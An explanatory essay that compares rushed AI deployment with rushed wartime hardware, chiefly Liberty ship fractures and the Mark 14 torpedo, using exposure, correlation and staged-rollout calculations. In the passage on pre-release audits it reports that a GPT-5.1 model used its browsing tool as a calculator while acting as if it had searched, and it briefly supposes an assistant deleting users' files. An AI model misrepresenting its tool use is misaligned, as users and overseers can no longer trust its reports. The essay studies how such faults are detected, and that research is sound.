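# How rushed AI deployment differs from rushed wartime hardware

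## How to compare rushed ships and missiles with rushed AI

Rushed deployment means using a machine or program before its makers or buyers have finished the testing they would normally require. Armed forces have often done this in wartime, sending out ships, torpedoes and missiles and discovering their faults in service. Some people expect competition to have the same effect on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly on AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. The comparison may mislead because a model is software. Its developer can change it overnight, which should make rushing less harmful than it was with ships, but the same model can also run in millions of places at once, which may make rushing more dangerous.

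American defence officials have an older word for part of this. They call the overlap between developing a weapon and producing it "concurrency". In *Weapon Systems*, Conahan (1990) told the Senate on behalf of Congress's audit agency that officials measured concurrency by how much operational testing came before the decision to produce. He cited the B-1B bomber as a warning. The Pentagon decided to produce it in October 1981 and began operational tests three years later. By 1990, after costly attempts to fix its defensive electronics, the aircraft still could not do what its buyers had expected.

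A weapons programme usually has a test plan, so an auditor can count the tests it skipped. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) recounts that the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, went through only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. AI developers have no shared test plan, so an auditor has to compare a release with the developer's usual practice or stated plan, both of which can change from one release to the next.

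A company can overlap design, testing and delivery to work fast without skipping the tests, so overlap by itself is not the problem. In 2025 GAO, the agency for which Conahan had testified, criticised the Defense Department for doing roughly the opposite. The department fixed a weapon's requirements years ahead and worked through rigid steps, which risked delivering something obsolete. GAO pointed to leading companies that design, test and deliver in overlapping cycles, with users trying the product throughout.

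### Why rivals skip tests

People often hurry because somebody else may get there first. The Congressional Budget Office's *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988) lists the benefits of overlapping development and production: a military can meet a new enemy threat sooner or establish a technological lead, and the weapon is less likely to go out of date early. These benefits are real, and in a war an unreliable weapon may be better than none, but the drawbacks appear later. After a presidential order of 2002 to field missile defences rapidly, the US Missile Defense Agency began producing interceptors before it had finished developing them. In 2012 GAO reported that failed flight tests had forced the agency to suspend or slow production of three of the four interceptors it was then making.

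Scharre extends the argument to military AI. He denies that there was an AI arms race in the usual sense, since spending was far too small, but he thinks a perceived race is enough to make militaries field systems early. Militaries already tolerate accidents, which accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. He also notes that militaries want systems they can trust on the battlefield, which discourages them from rushing. His Osprey example is only partly about rivalry, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which can rush a weapon even in peacetime.

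There is less direct evidence that rivalry leads AI developers to skip tests than one might expect, given how often people claim it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". Because the definition already includes this effect, the survey is evidence of what experts worry about, not of how developers behave.

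In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to observe the behaviour directly. They paired participants for a game in which each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. A Safe choice moved the player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The ceiling on that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The results did not support either of the predictions the researchers had made before looking at the data: that players would be more careful under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

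In a later, exploratory analysis, they found that players chose Unsafe more often after the rival had just done so, and more often when they had fallen behind. The response to the rival's last move is the more robust result. The effect of race position was statistically significant at the usual threshold in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Every player was in a race, so no analysis of these data can measure the effect of racing against a calmer group. The experiment makes it plausible that competitors copy each other's haste, but it doesn't show how much of the haste would have happened anyway.

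Customers can add to the pressure. For example, a Pentagon strategy memo calls for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

### Two claims about software

If some AI does go out too early, how much harm follows depends on two claims that pull in opposite directions.

Software faults are easier to correct than hardware faults. Many AI models are hosted on the provider's own computers, so the provider can repair the model for every user, or roll everyone back to the earlier version, without touching anyone's machine. Hardware has to be fixed one ship, missile or aircraft at a time. Conahan mentions the F/A-18 fighter, which needed expensive retrofits after operational tests found problems in aircraft already in production. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes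 how the developers of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders, updated the live system while units were fighting, in days rather than months. Ease of recovery also matters to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for resilience as the main answer to AI risk.

The opposing claim is that software faults appear everywhere at once. All copies of a program have the same code, and all running copies of a model have the same trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so any defect in the code or parameters is in every copy. Ships of one class can share a fault too, but they join the fleet one at a time, whereas a single update can put a new defect into every copy on the same afternoon.

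Both claims seem right, though the claim about easy correction has exceptions. Providers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Some faults also lie outside the code. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the system had performed as designed and that operators under stress had misread ambiguous signals. New code can reach every ship in days, but crews still need time to train with it.

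### Four measures

To weigh the two claims against each other one needs to separate things that the word "fast" runs together.

- Detection time is the time from the first use of a faulty version until those responsible recognise the fault.
- Repair time is the time from that recognition until they have corrected or withdrawn the last affected copy.
- Exposure is the number of copies or users with the fault, multiplied by the time for which they have it.
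- Lasting harm is the damage that remains after the correction, such as a death or a leaked secret.

Software's main advantage over ships and missiles is that it can be repaired faster, but being able to send out an update in an hour doesn't help until someone notices the fault.

Suppose an army has 50 missile launchers with a bad valve. It takes a year to recognise the fault and two more years to replace the valves. If, for simplicity, every launcher keeps its bad valve until the end of the third year, the exposure is 50 × 1,095 days, or 54,750 launcher-days. Now suppose a company sends a faulty update to an AI assistant with 2 million users. It recognises the fault after two days and completes a rollback at the end of the third. The exposure is 2,000,000 × 3 days, or 6 million user-days, which is about 110 times as large even though the fault lasted three days instead of three years. To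 match the launchers' exposure, the company would have had to notice the fault and reverse the update within about 39 minutes.

Greater exposure does not by itself make the assistant the worse case, because exposure measures only the opportunity for harm. The comparison also depends on how severe each failure is and whether the correction can undo it. A failure during one launcher-day in an air raid can kill people, while one user-day with a slightly worse assistant may do negligible harm. Some harm also outlasts the correction. If the faulty assistant deleted files during the three days before the rollback, restoring the old assistant would not bring them back.

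### What correlation changes

Exposure also leaves out whether the copies fail together. Correlation, written ρ (rho), is how much the failure of one copy raises the chance that another fails. At 0 the copies fail independently, and at 1 either all of them fail or none do.

Take n copies, each of which fails on a given day with probability p, and let every pair of copies have the same correlation ρ. Then

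expected number of failures = np

variance of the number of failures = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average. Each of the n copies contributes p(1−p) to the variance, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of copies contributes a further ρp(1−p). With 1,000 copies there are 999,000 pairs, so the pairs contribute most of the variance even when ρ is small. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, by Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, gives the same formula in slightly different notation. Researchers have needed such models for loans that default in clusters and for computer storage units that fail together.

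With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01 the numbers come out as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures per day | Standard deviation | Chance that a second copy fails, given that one has | Chance of a day with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 10.9% | about 65% |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | 100% | 99% |

The 65% depends on an extra assumption, because p and ρ alone do not determine the whole distribution. It comes from the beta-binomial model, in which all copies share a failure probability that varies from day to day. In that model, the fleet with ρ = 0.1 has no failures on about two days in three and an average of nearly 30 on the other days. A few days without failures are therefore weak evidence of safety when copies share their faults, and someone who saw only those days might well judge this fleet safer than the independent one, which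 has about ten failures every day.

The average number of failures is 10 in every row, so correlation doesn't change the expected bill if each failure costs the same, such as a refund of a fixed sum. Correlation matters when losses grow faster than the number of failures, as they do when reserves run out. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 copies keeps 50 spares. If the copies fail independently, the spares will practically never run out, because 50 failures is more than twelve standard deviations above the average. At ρ = 1, all 1,000 copies fail on one day in a hundred, and there are no spares for 950 of them.

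Correlation also makes some losses less likely. Suppose each copy has a 1-in-100 chance of failing on a given day, and a single failure does all the damage, for instance by letting a secret out. Then 1,000 independent copies are nearly certain to cause the loss on any given day, while perfectly correlated copies cause it on one day in a hundred. Whether identical copies are more dangerous therefore depends on how the losses add up.

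ρ can be below 1 even when the systems are identical. Two missiles with the same software fault fail together only if both meet the conditions that trigger it, and two copies of an AI model may receive different requests. How strongly real copies fail together has to be measured case by case.

### Staged rollout

A developer can limit exposure before anyone knows of a fault by staged rollout: giving a new version to a small share of users first and widening only if no fault appears. Suppose that each of m trial users independently reveals the fault with probability q. One user fails to reveal it with probability 1−q, all m fail to reveal it with probability (1−q)^m, and so

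chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1−q)^m

With q = 1 in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 users has a 63% chance of revealing the fault, and a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/q users. In the invented example, a three-day trial with 30,000 users would have cut the exposure from 6 million user-days to 90,000, which is still more than the launchers' exposure over three years.

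Warships get a similar trial when a navy tests the lead ship before building the rest of the class. Conahan reported that the US Navy could have as many as 17 DDG-51 destroyers under construction or on order before the lead ship had finished testing. A company that fears a rival's release is also tempted to go ahead before its trial ends, though that trial may take days, while a lead ship's takes years.

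The formula matters most for rare faults. Test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting large-scale failures from small tests. It uses a more general form of the same formula, in which each query has its own probability of drawing out the bad behaviour. Testers measure that probability for each test query, even when a single answer looks fine, and then extrapolate from the ten worst queries. When the method was used to forecast misuse risks for 90,000 queries from a test of 900, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That helps testers decide where to look harder, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin. If q is ten times smaller than the forecast, a trial needs ten times as many users.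 The method also requires testers to know which behaviour to measure.

That requirement is the weak point of trials in general. If nobody measures the relevant sign of a fault, q is zero, and a trial of any size will miss it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI likewise separate the difficulty of getting enough data points, which corresponds to m, from the difficulty of making an audit sensitive enough to notice misbehaviour, which is part of q. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; by the formula, the chance is about 10%.

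In their clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. OpenAI recognised this "calculator hacking" only after release. Williams and colleagues then ran their automated audit on simulated conversations and found that it would have caught the behaviour beforehand. The failure was frequent enough to appear in a sample, but no one had been tracking that category. This is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, so it shows little about how well the audit would detect rarer ones.

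For the later GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 instances of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Releasing a model to actual users in stages avoids this error, which is a reason not to replace staged rollouts with simulation.

The formula holds only if the people in the trial resemble later users and the trial lasts long enough for the fault to appear. Ten thousand real users drafting office emails for a week will not reveal a fault that arises in medical questions, or one that builds up over a month. Kreps makes a similar point about military exercises, which may overstate readiness because they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy.

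### One failure as evidence about every copy

Copies of the same system share corrections as well as faults. In the table above, the failure of one copy raises the chance that another fails from 1% to 10.9% when ρ is 0.1, and to 100% when ρ is 1. This is bad for an operator whose spares are running out, but it also means that engineers can learn about all the copies from a single failure, and that one correction will fix them all. If 1,000 organisations each ran a different system, engineers would learn little about the other 999 from a fault in one, and each system would need its own repair.

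Having many copies also brings the first failure forward. Suppose a fault appears with probability 1 in 10,000 per copy per day. Fifty launchers will take about 200 days, on average, to produce the first failure. An assistant with 2 million users will produce about 200 failures on the first day. The company learns of the fault almost at once, but about 200 failures happen before it can reasonably respond, compared with one for the army. Learning of the fault sooner is worth those extra failures if each is minor, but not nearly worth it if each one can kill.

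Evidence of a model's faults is useful only when someone combines it. If 200 users each see one odd answer, they may all dismiss it as bad luck. Kreps says every AI-assisted recommendation in military use should carry a timestamp, the model version and the supporting evidence, because commanders cannot diagnose mistakes without such records. The same records would let a developer see that 200 complaints concern one version of one model.

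## How Liberty ships and Mark 14 torpedoes were repaired during the war

American yards rushed to build welded merchant ships during the Second World War. About one in five cracked, and a few broke in two. American submarines, meanwhile, carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often exploded early or not at all. The ships shared a weakness that caused visible damage in only some of them, while the torpedo's faults spoiled shots across the whole submarine force. Engineers and crews corrected many of these problems during the war.

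Only the ships were rushed in the everyday sense. The yards had to build merchant ships faster than German submarines could sink them, and their main product was the Liberty ship, a standard freighter. According to a case study from UNC Charlotte, the United States built 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1937 and 5,777 between 1939 and 1945; one yard finished a Liberty ship in five days. The Mark 14 was already in production before the United States entered the war, and its developers left out realistic tests mainly to save money and to keep a secret. It still belongs in the comparison because the Navy took it to war without those tests.

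### Why a crack could cross a whole ship

Shipyards gained much of their speed by welding plates together instead of riveting them. Unlike riveting, which leaves the plates separate, welding fuses them into what is effectively one sheet of steel.

On the night of 16 January 1943, the Schenectady, a new tanker of the standard T2 type, was docked near Portland, Oregon, when its deck and sides split just behind the bridge. There were no waves at the time. According to a description quoted in lecture notes by Roeder, people heard the noise at least a mile away and only the bottom plating held. The steel had failed by brittle fracture, in which metal hardly stretches and a crack runs through it almost at once. Few shipbuilders expected this of steel, which normally stretches a good deal before it breaks. *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008) summarises the account of the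 investigation in Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*. The broken pieces fitted back together in their original shape, so the plates could not have stretched much before they broke.

Such a fracture needs a load, a notch, and steel that cracks easily at notches. A ship's hull bends like a long beam. When a wave lifts its middle, or when ballast weighs down its ends, as it did in the Schenectady, the hull arches and the deck comes under tension. A notch is anything that concentrates the tension in a small area, such as a flaw in a weld, a dent or a sharp corner. The Liberty ship's original plans had square corners on the cargo hatches. The hatch opening had no steel to carry the tension, so the tension passed around it and concentrated at the corners. A rounded corner spreads the same tension over more metal.

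Good steel yields a little at a notch, which blunts the notch. Notch-sensitive steel cracks instead, and cold makes it more likely to crack. Buyers did not check for this. TWI, a welding research organisation, says that the Schenectady's steel was of a quality that shipbuilders knew to be acceptable for riveted ships. The steel mattered less in a riveted ship because each plate was a separate piece of metal, and a crack usually stopped at the plate's edge. Welding joined the plates into continuous metal, so a crack could run right around the hull.

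Investigators first suspected the welds, and inspectors did find bad ones, including a shortcut so common that it had its own name, "slugging". By Sinclair's account, tests then showed that slugged welds were if anything stronger than correct ones. The cracks also tended to run away from the welds into the plates. British researchers later measured the stresses on full-sized ships and found little difference between welded and riveted hulls. Many people continued to believe in riveting until those trials. Rivets did stop cracks, though not for the reasons people gave.

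### What the 1946 figures count

The US government opened an inquiry on 20 April 1943, and its Board of Investigation published a final report in 1946. The Board considered 4,694 welded merchant ships from the emergency building programme, and TWI reports that 970 of them had fractures. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) gives the Board's figures for the worst cases. Twenty-five ships, about one in 188, fractured completely across the bottom or the strength deck (the deck that carries most of the bending load). Eight of those ships were lost, about one in 587 of all the ships considered, and structural failures killed 26 people.

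Writers often misstate which ships these figures cover. UNC Charlotte calls the 4,694 "Liberty ships and T2 tankers", but Sinclair's summary of the official data also includes other types of ship, among them two of the three ships with the most incidents. Roeder puts the number of Liberty ships at 2,700. Time magazine had earlier reported serious structural failures in 62 of the 1,917 Liberty ships delivered by 1 February 1944, or 3.2%. This is close to the rate for the wider fleet, in which UNC Charlotte counts 127 ships, or 2.7%, with Class I fractures, the most serious kind.

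*Fracture*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, gives a much higher figure. It states that some 30% of Liberty ships suffered "catastrophic fracture" at the start of the programme, and that later design changes reduced this to 5%. The 30% figure seems implausible if "catastrophic" means something like breaking in two. It probably includes lesser cracks or covers only a small early group.

The Board blamed the fractures on the combination of notches and steel that was notch-sensitive at the ships' operating temperatures. It also assigned causes to 2,504 fractures recorded up to August 1945. According to UNC Charlotte, faulty workmanship caused 25%, workmanship and design together caused 20%, and in the remaining 55% the design was so poor that perfect workmanship would hardly have helped. More than half of the fractures therefore came from a design that every yard shared, rather than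 from inexperienced welders working at speed.

### Why most of the ships held

The drawings could have been at fault even though four-fifths of the ships had no recorded fracture. A hull with a badly designed corner could sail for years without being exposed to the combination of load and cold that would break it.

Temperature seems to have mattered most. The air was a few degrees below freezing when the Schenectady broke, and the fleet's worst month for Class I failures was January 1944, with 20. Ships sailing in ballast, without cargo, also appeared to be at greater risk. The steel varied between batches, and some was so sensitive that it could crack in tropical waters. American steel generally had less manganese relative to its carbon than British steel did, and British-built welded ships had less trouble. Handling may also have had an effect. According to Sinclair, ships in British or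 Norwegian service cracked less often than those in American service, and ships in Soviet service more often. Elphick attributes this partly to inexperienced American officers, who may have put their ships through rougher seas, and partly to the cold waters where the Soviets sailed. According to Time, Joseph Curran, the president of a seamen's union, told investigators that slow Liberty ships often had to run at full speed through huge waves to keep their places in a convoy.

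The tanker Capitan, built during the war for the US Maritime Commission, broke in two in December 1948 while under tow to Baltimore with empty tanks. *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949) traced the fracture to small cracks in a steel moulding along the edge of the hull. Something, probably a mooring post or a pile, had bumped the moulding earlier, and corrosion in the cracks showed that they had been there for a considerable time before the ship broke. They lay next to a welded fitting at the end of the superstructure, where stress was already high because the hull abruptly became less stiff. On the last day, the air temperature fell from 69°F at noon to 34°F at midnight, while the water stayed near 78°F. The steel above the deck became more brittle and shrank more than the warmer steel beneath it, which added to the tension. The sea also got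 rough. In a covering letter, the government's Ship Structure Committee said that the steel had met the standards of its day and that the crew could not have foreseen or prevented the failure.

The correlation between ship failures, in the formula given earlier, was therefore somewhere between 0 and 1. Winter raised the risk for many ships at once, but each failure also depended on a notch in that ship's hull and the conditions it met on a particular night.

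### Straps, bars and rounded corners

In Sinclair's account, the first sign of trouble came in February 1942, when a welder working on the Ocean Justice, a ship for the British, watched cracks run through the steel on a cold morning. Reports of major cracks at sea and in port began to build up in November. From February 1943 it became clear that ships from all the yards were cracking, although many of the early reports had involved yards run by the industrialist Henry Kaiser, which could have suggested bad work by one builder. Investigators sent ships' masters a questionnaire, and by the end of April they knew of more than 100 incidents, including 28 Class I failures. The answers also pointed clearly to cold as a factor. The official investigation came about 14 months after the first reported crack, though people in the industry had recognised a problem by the end of 1942.

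Workers began repairing Liberty ships before anyone understood why the hulls cracked. Researchers did not reproduce the cracking in a laboratory until 1944, but they had already seen that cracks usually stopped at riveted seams, which could be added to a welded ship. To fit crack arrestors, workers cut four long slots in the plating and riveted a steel strap over each. A crack running across the hull would stop at a slot, while the strap carried the load across the gap. A gunwale bar served a similar purpose at the edge of the deck, where it joined the deck and side with rivets instead of a weld. Designers also changed the Liberty ship's plans to round off the hatch corners.

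Shipyards could build these changes into new ships. Ships already at sea had to come into a yard, which was expensive and took them out of service. Sinclair says about 1,000 finished Liberty ships received the modifications. The authorities also changed the ballasting instructions, which a ship's officers could follow on the next voyage without any yard work.

The ships' record after these changes was good, though some accounts overstate it. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship with gunwale bars ever failed in service, and no ship with anti-fracture devices had failed by the end of the war. The Board judged that the corrective measures had together curbed a "serious epidemic" of fractures. Because the yards changed design, steel and workmanship in the same period, the figures don't isolate the effect of the straps. The benefit also took time to appear. Incidents of all kinds peaked in March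 1944, almost a year after the inquiry opened, by which time the yards had put many more ships to sea.

A crack arrestor limits how far a crack can run but doesn't prevent it from starting. In a 1949 letter, the Ship Structure Committee conceded that arrestors were "only a defensive solution" and that research had found no other remedy for existing ships. In February 1952 two T2 tankers, the Pendleton and the Fort Mercer, broke in two in the same winter storm. Both had the four required arrestors, according to the Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021). The Pendleton had run aground the year before, and Cushing notes that it broke in the same section of the hull. The repair time for these ships therefore has no clear end, since the yards reduced the danger within about a year of the inquiry, but some of the old steel was still breaking nine years after the Schenectady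 broke.

Even so, the trade-off was a good one for a country at war. The emergency programme lost eight of its 4,694 ships to fracture, and the rest carried the cargo the Allies needed. Curran, usually a harsh critic of American shipping, called the Liberty an excellent ship for its wartime purpose.

### A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep

The Mark 14 is much harder to defend on these grounds. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for it, and the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed and tested it. Jolie (1978) estimates in *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development* that manufacturers made about 13,000 during the war. Newport's budget for torpedo research in the 1920s was about $30,000 a year, enough to buy three torpedoes at around $10,000 each, and nobody wanted to blow them up in tests. Cox (2017) points out in *H-008-3*, an official Navy history,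 that the Navy fired no production torpedoes at a real target before the war.

The first of the three faults to come out was that the torpedo ran too deep and passed under its target. A torpedo controls its depth by measuring water pressure. In still water pressure depends only on depth, but water flowing past a moving body changes the pressure at its surface. At the nose the pressure is higher than in still water. Expressed as a height of water, the excess is

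h = v² / 2g

where v is the torpedo's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A technical history published by the Naval Submarine League gives 39 feet of seawater at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. Farther back the pressure drops below its still-water value, and on the tapered tail it is noticeably low. Newport's designers had moved the depth control to the tail. It sensed too little pressure there, responded as if the torpedo were too shallow, and steered it down. If the pressure at the tail was low by only 11% of the 88 feet, that alone would produce an error of about 10 feet.

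Newport might have noticed this if its measuring instrument had not made the same error. The recorder that logged a test torpedo's depth also worked by pressure, and it sat where the pressure was low by almost the same amount, so its readings agreed with the depth control. Checking the recorder in a tank of still water did not reveal the error, which appeared only when water was flowing past. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which show true depth, but nets hang crookedly in a current. When the nets and the recorder disagreed, Newport trusted the recorder.

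The depth error had a second cause. The Bureau had increased the explosive charge in steps, from 507 pounds to 668, without making the test heads heavier to match, so armed torpedoes were heavier at the nose than the ones Newport tested. Fleet exercises didn't reveal the fault either, because crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target ship, to avoid damaging either, and nobody asked how far under it they ran. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's history of the Bureau during the war, records a missed warning from 1938. A destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes failed in practice runs, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The officer the Bureau sent gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

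In October 1941 tests at Newport indicated that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, captains began to report misses they could not explain. On 24 December the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets, the last four from a textbook position, and none hit. The Bureau at first blamed the captains, but its evidence was confusing. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their shots and others with fewer than 10%, using the same equipment in the same waters. In April 1942, after more tests, the Bureau told the submarine force about the four-foot error.

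The true error was more than twice as large. On 20 June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, had his men fire torpedoes through a fishing net in Frenchman's Bay, without the Bureau's approval and at some risk to his career. The first, set for 10 feet, cut the net at 25, according to HistoryNet, and two more the next day ran 8 and 11 feet deeper than set. The Bureau disputed his method. After Lockwood repeated the tests and the head of the Navy intervened, the Bureau confirmed an error of 10 feet on 1 August 1942. By the time of the net tests, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, a year's production.

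Once the Navy admitted the error, captains first corrected for it by setting their torpedoes 10 feet shallower, which required no new parts. The error was easy to allow for because it was nearly the same in every torpedo. The Bureau distributed modification kits in late 1942, although according to the Naval Submarine League's technical history, moving the pressure sensor to the middle of the torpedo began only in the second half of 1943.

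### The secret exploder

Once the torpedoes ran higher, more of them reached their targets, and it became obvious that many exploded too soon. The Mark 6 exploder, which set off the charge, had a magnetic feature. Several navies tried magnetic exploders because an explosion under a ship could break its keel. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, so a torpedo passing beneath it moves through a changing field, which induces a voltage in a coil. In the Mark 6, that voltage triggered an electronic tube, which released the firing pin.

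The American magnetic exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the earth's magnetic field. It worked best where the field is steep, as it is at Newport, and worked poorly near the magnetic equator, where the field is almost flat. Most of the tests took place at the same magnetic latitude. The Navy ran few live tests. The Bureau's history says that the first shot, on 8 May 1926, sank an old submarine. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two shots at the hulk, one of which ran under the keel without exploding. The Navy did no further destructive tests with the magnetic feature before the war. One success in two shots is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 99%, at the 95% confidence level, and one success in one shot would also have proved little.

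Secrecy made this worse. Until 1941 the Bureau gave submarines a dummy version that lacked the magnetic feature, and most of the fleet didn't know the real one existed. When Newport reported unexplained early explosions in 1939, a visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and warned that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The changes that followed were inadequate.

The depth fault had hidden the exploder fault, because a torpedo far below a ship might not sense it. The two faults could also cancel out, since a torpedo aimed at a ship's side would sometimes run under it by mistake and explode there anyway. After August 1942 captains set their torpedoes to run shallower, so the torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull, and many exploded as much as 50 feet short. Through a periscope an early explosion could look like a hit. Submariners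 thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. By Cox's account, seven would have hit if they had not exploded early. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, also had intercepts of Japanese messages that described such explosions.

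According to a chronology from the Naval Submarine League, the Bureau accepted on 27 April that the exploder tended to go off early at shallow settings, and recommended disconnecting the magnetic feature for contact shots. In May it proposed a longer distance before the exploder armed itself, along with a list of further conditions. The head of the Navy rejected the longer distance. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch the magnetic feature off. The next day the Bureau asked why. The Bureau's own history, *Torpedoes*, dates the order to 24 July, but 24 June is much more likely, since Cox and both accounts from the League give that date and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, also has June.

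Submarines in the South West Pacific were outside Nimitz's command, and the admiral in charge there, who had worked on torpedo design, kept the feature in use. The League's technical history dates his change of course to December 1943, while its chronology dates it to March 1944. According to the Bureau's history, his boats had orders to stop using the feature by the spring of 1944. Whichever date is right, some crews were still using the feature six to nine months after others had condemned it.

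### Perfect shots that failed

Switching off the magnetic feature stopped the torpedoes from exploding too early and exposed the last of the three faults. The torpedoes now had to hit the hull to explode, and many that hit it did not explode.

On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa crippled a very large Japanese tanker and then kept firing torpedoes at it as it lay still. Eight of the shots were from 850 yards at right angles to the hull, the ideal position. The crew fired 15 torpedoes in all and claimed 12 hits, but none exploded after the first two salvos. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for examination.

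A mid-1943 report from the Pacific submarine command had listed nine failures of the contact exploder against more than 600 hits. At that rate, eight duds in a row, as the Tinosa had, would almost never happen. Lockwood ordered more tests. His men fired two armed torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, then recovered the one that failed to explode and took it apart. They also dropped ten dummy warheads, each with a real exploder, from 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven were duds. If shots fail independently at that rate, eight in a row would all fail about 6% of the time.

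The torpedo's speed caused the failures. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so a head-on impact pressed it against its guides. The same mechanism had worked in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3. The stopping force grows with the square of the speed, so it had nearly doubled ((46.3 / 33.5)² ≈ 1.91), and it bent or jammed the guides before the pin could strike properly. A glancing hit produced less force and set off the charge more often, so the best shots, which hit head-on, were the most likely to fail. Until new parts arrived, captains were advised to aim for a slanting hit.

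The repair was quick. Lockwood's men made lighter firing pins, which pressed less hard on the guides. The Bureau, which had found the same fault in its own tests in Chesapeake Bay, combined the lighter pin with a stronger spring. On 30 September 1943 the submarine Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes. By mid-October the crew of a repair ship there had made enough pins for every submarine going on patrol.

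### Where the time went

The detection times in the table start from the US entry into the war on 7 December 1941. The time for the contact exploder ends at the Tinosa's attack, since the tests followed soon after. All the detection times would be longer if they started from the Mark 14's first peacetime use.

| Fault of the Mark 14 | Recognised | Detection time | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | 1 August 1942 | nearly 8 months | Shallower settings at once; kits from late 1942; sensor moved from the second half of 1943 |
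| Magnetic exploder went off early | 24 June 1943 | about 18 months | Off at once in the Pacific Fleet; off in the South West Pacific between December 1943 and spring 1944 |
| Contact exploder failed on direct hits | 24 July 1943 | about 19 months | New pins from 30 September; on all submarines leaving Pearl Harbor by mid-October |

Histories give different months for the end of the trouble, mostly because they describe different events. NavWeaps gives September 1943, when the first new firing pins went to sea, and *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study of patrol reports, gives October. The Bureau's history describes performance as almost uniformly good by January 1944. A fourth problem, the torpedo's tendency to circle back towards the submarine, was never completely solved.

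The Navy took about 12 weeks after the Tinosa's attack to repair the contact exploder. If it could have changed every torpedo by radio in an afternoon, it would have saved those 12 weeks of the 22 months between Pearl Harbor and mid-October 1943. It would also have saved some further time, because each fault hid the next and correcting one earlier would have exposed the next sooner. It would not have saved the eight months before the Bureau accepted that the torpedoes ran deep. The fastest corrections to the ships and torpedoes were a new depth setting, a disconnected feature and a change to the ballasting instructions, all of which were already close to software updates.

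The Mark 14 also shows that hardware, like software, can have faults shared by every copy. Any Mark 14 with the original depth control ran deep for the same reason, so firing more of them at the same setting didn't help. Shared faults caused failures at different rates. The depth error affected practically every shot, the contact exploder failed in seven out of ten test drops, and estimates of how often the magnetic exploder went off early range from 2% to 10% of shots. The destroyers' torpedo, the Mark 15, had the same exploder but was fired less often early in the war, and the Navy found the trouble there after submariners had identified it in their own torpedoes. The German navy's torpedoes, though designed separately, had almost the same set of faults in depth control, magnetic exploder and contact exploder.

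The US Navy was still adding to its stock of torpedoes, and shipyards were still launching Liberty ships, as evidence of the defects came in. Both could therefore build the fixes into later torpedoes and ships, which is far cheaper than recalling finished ones.

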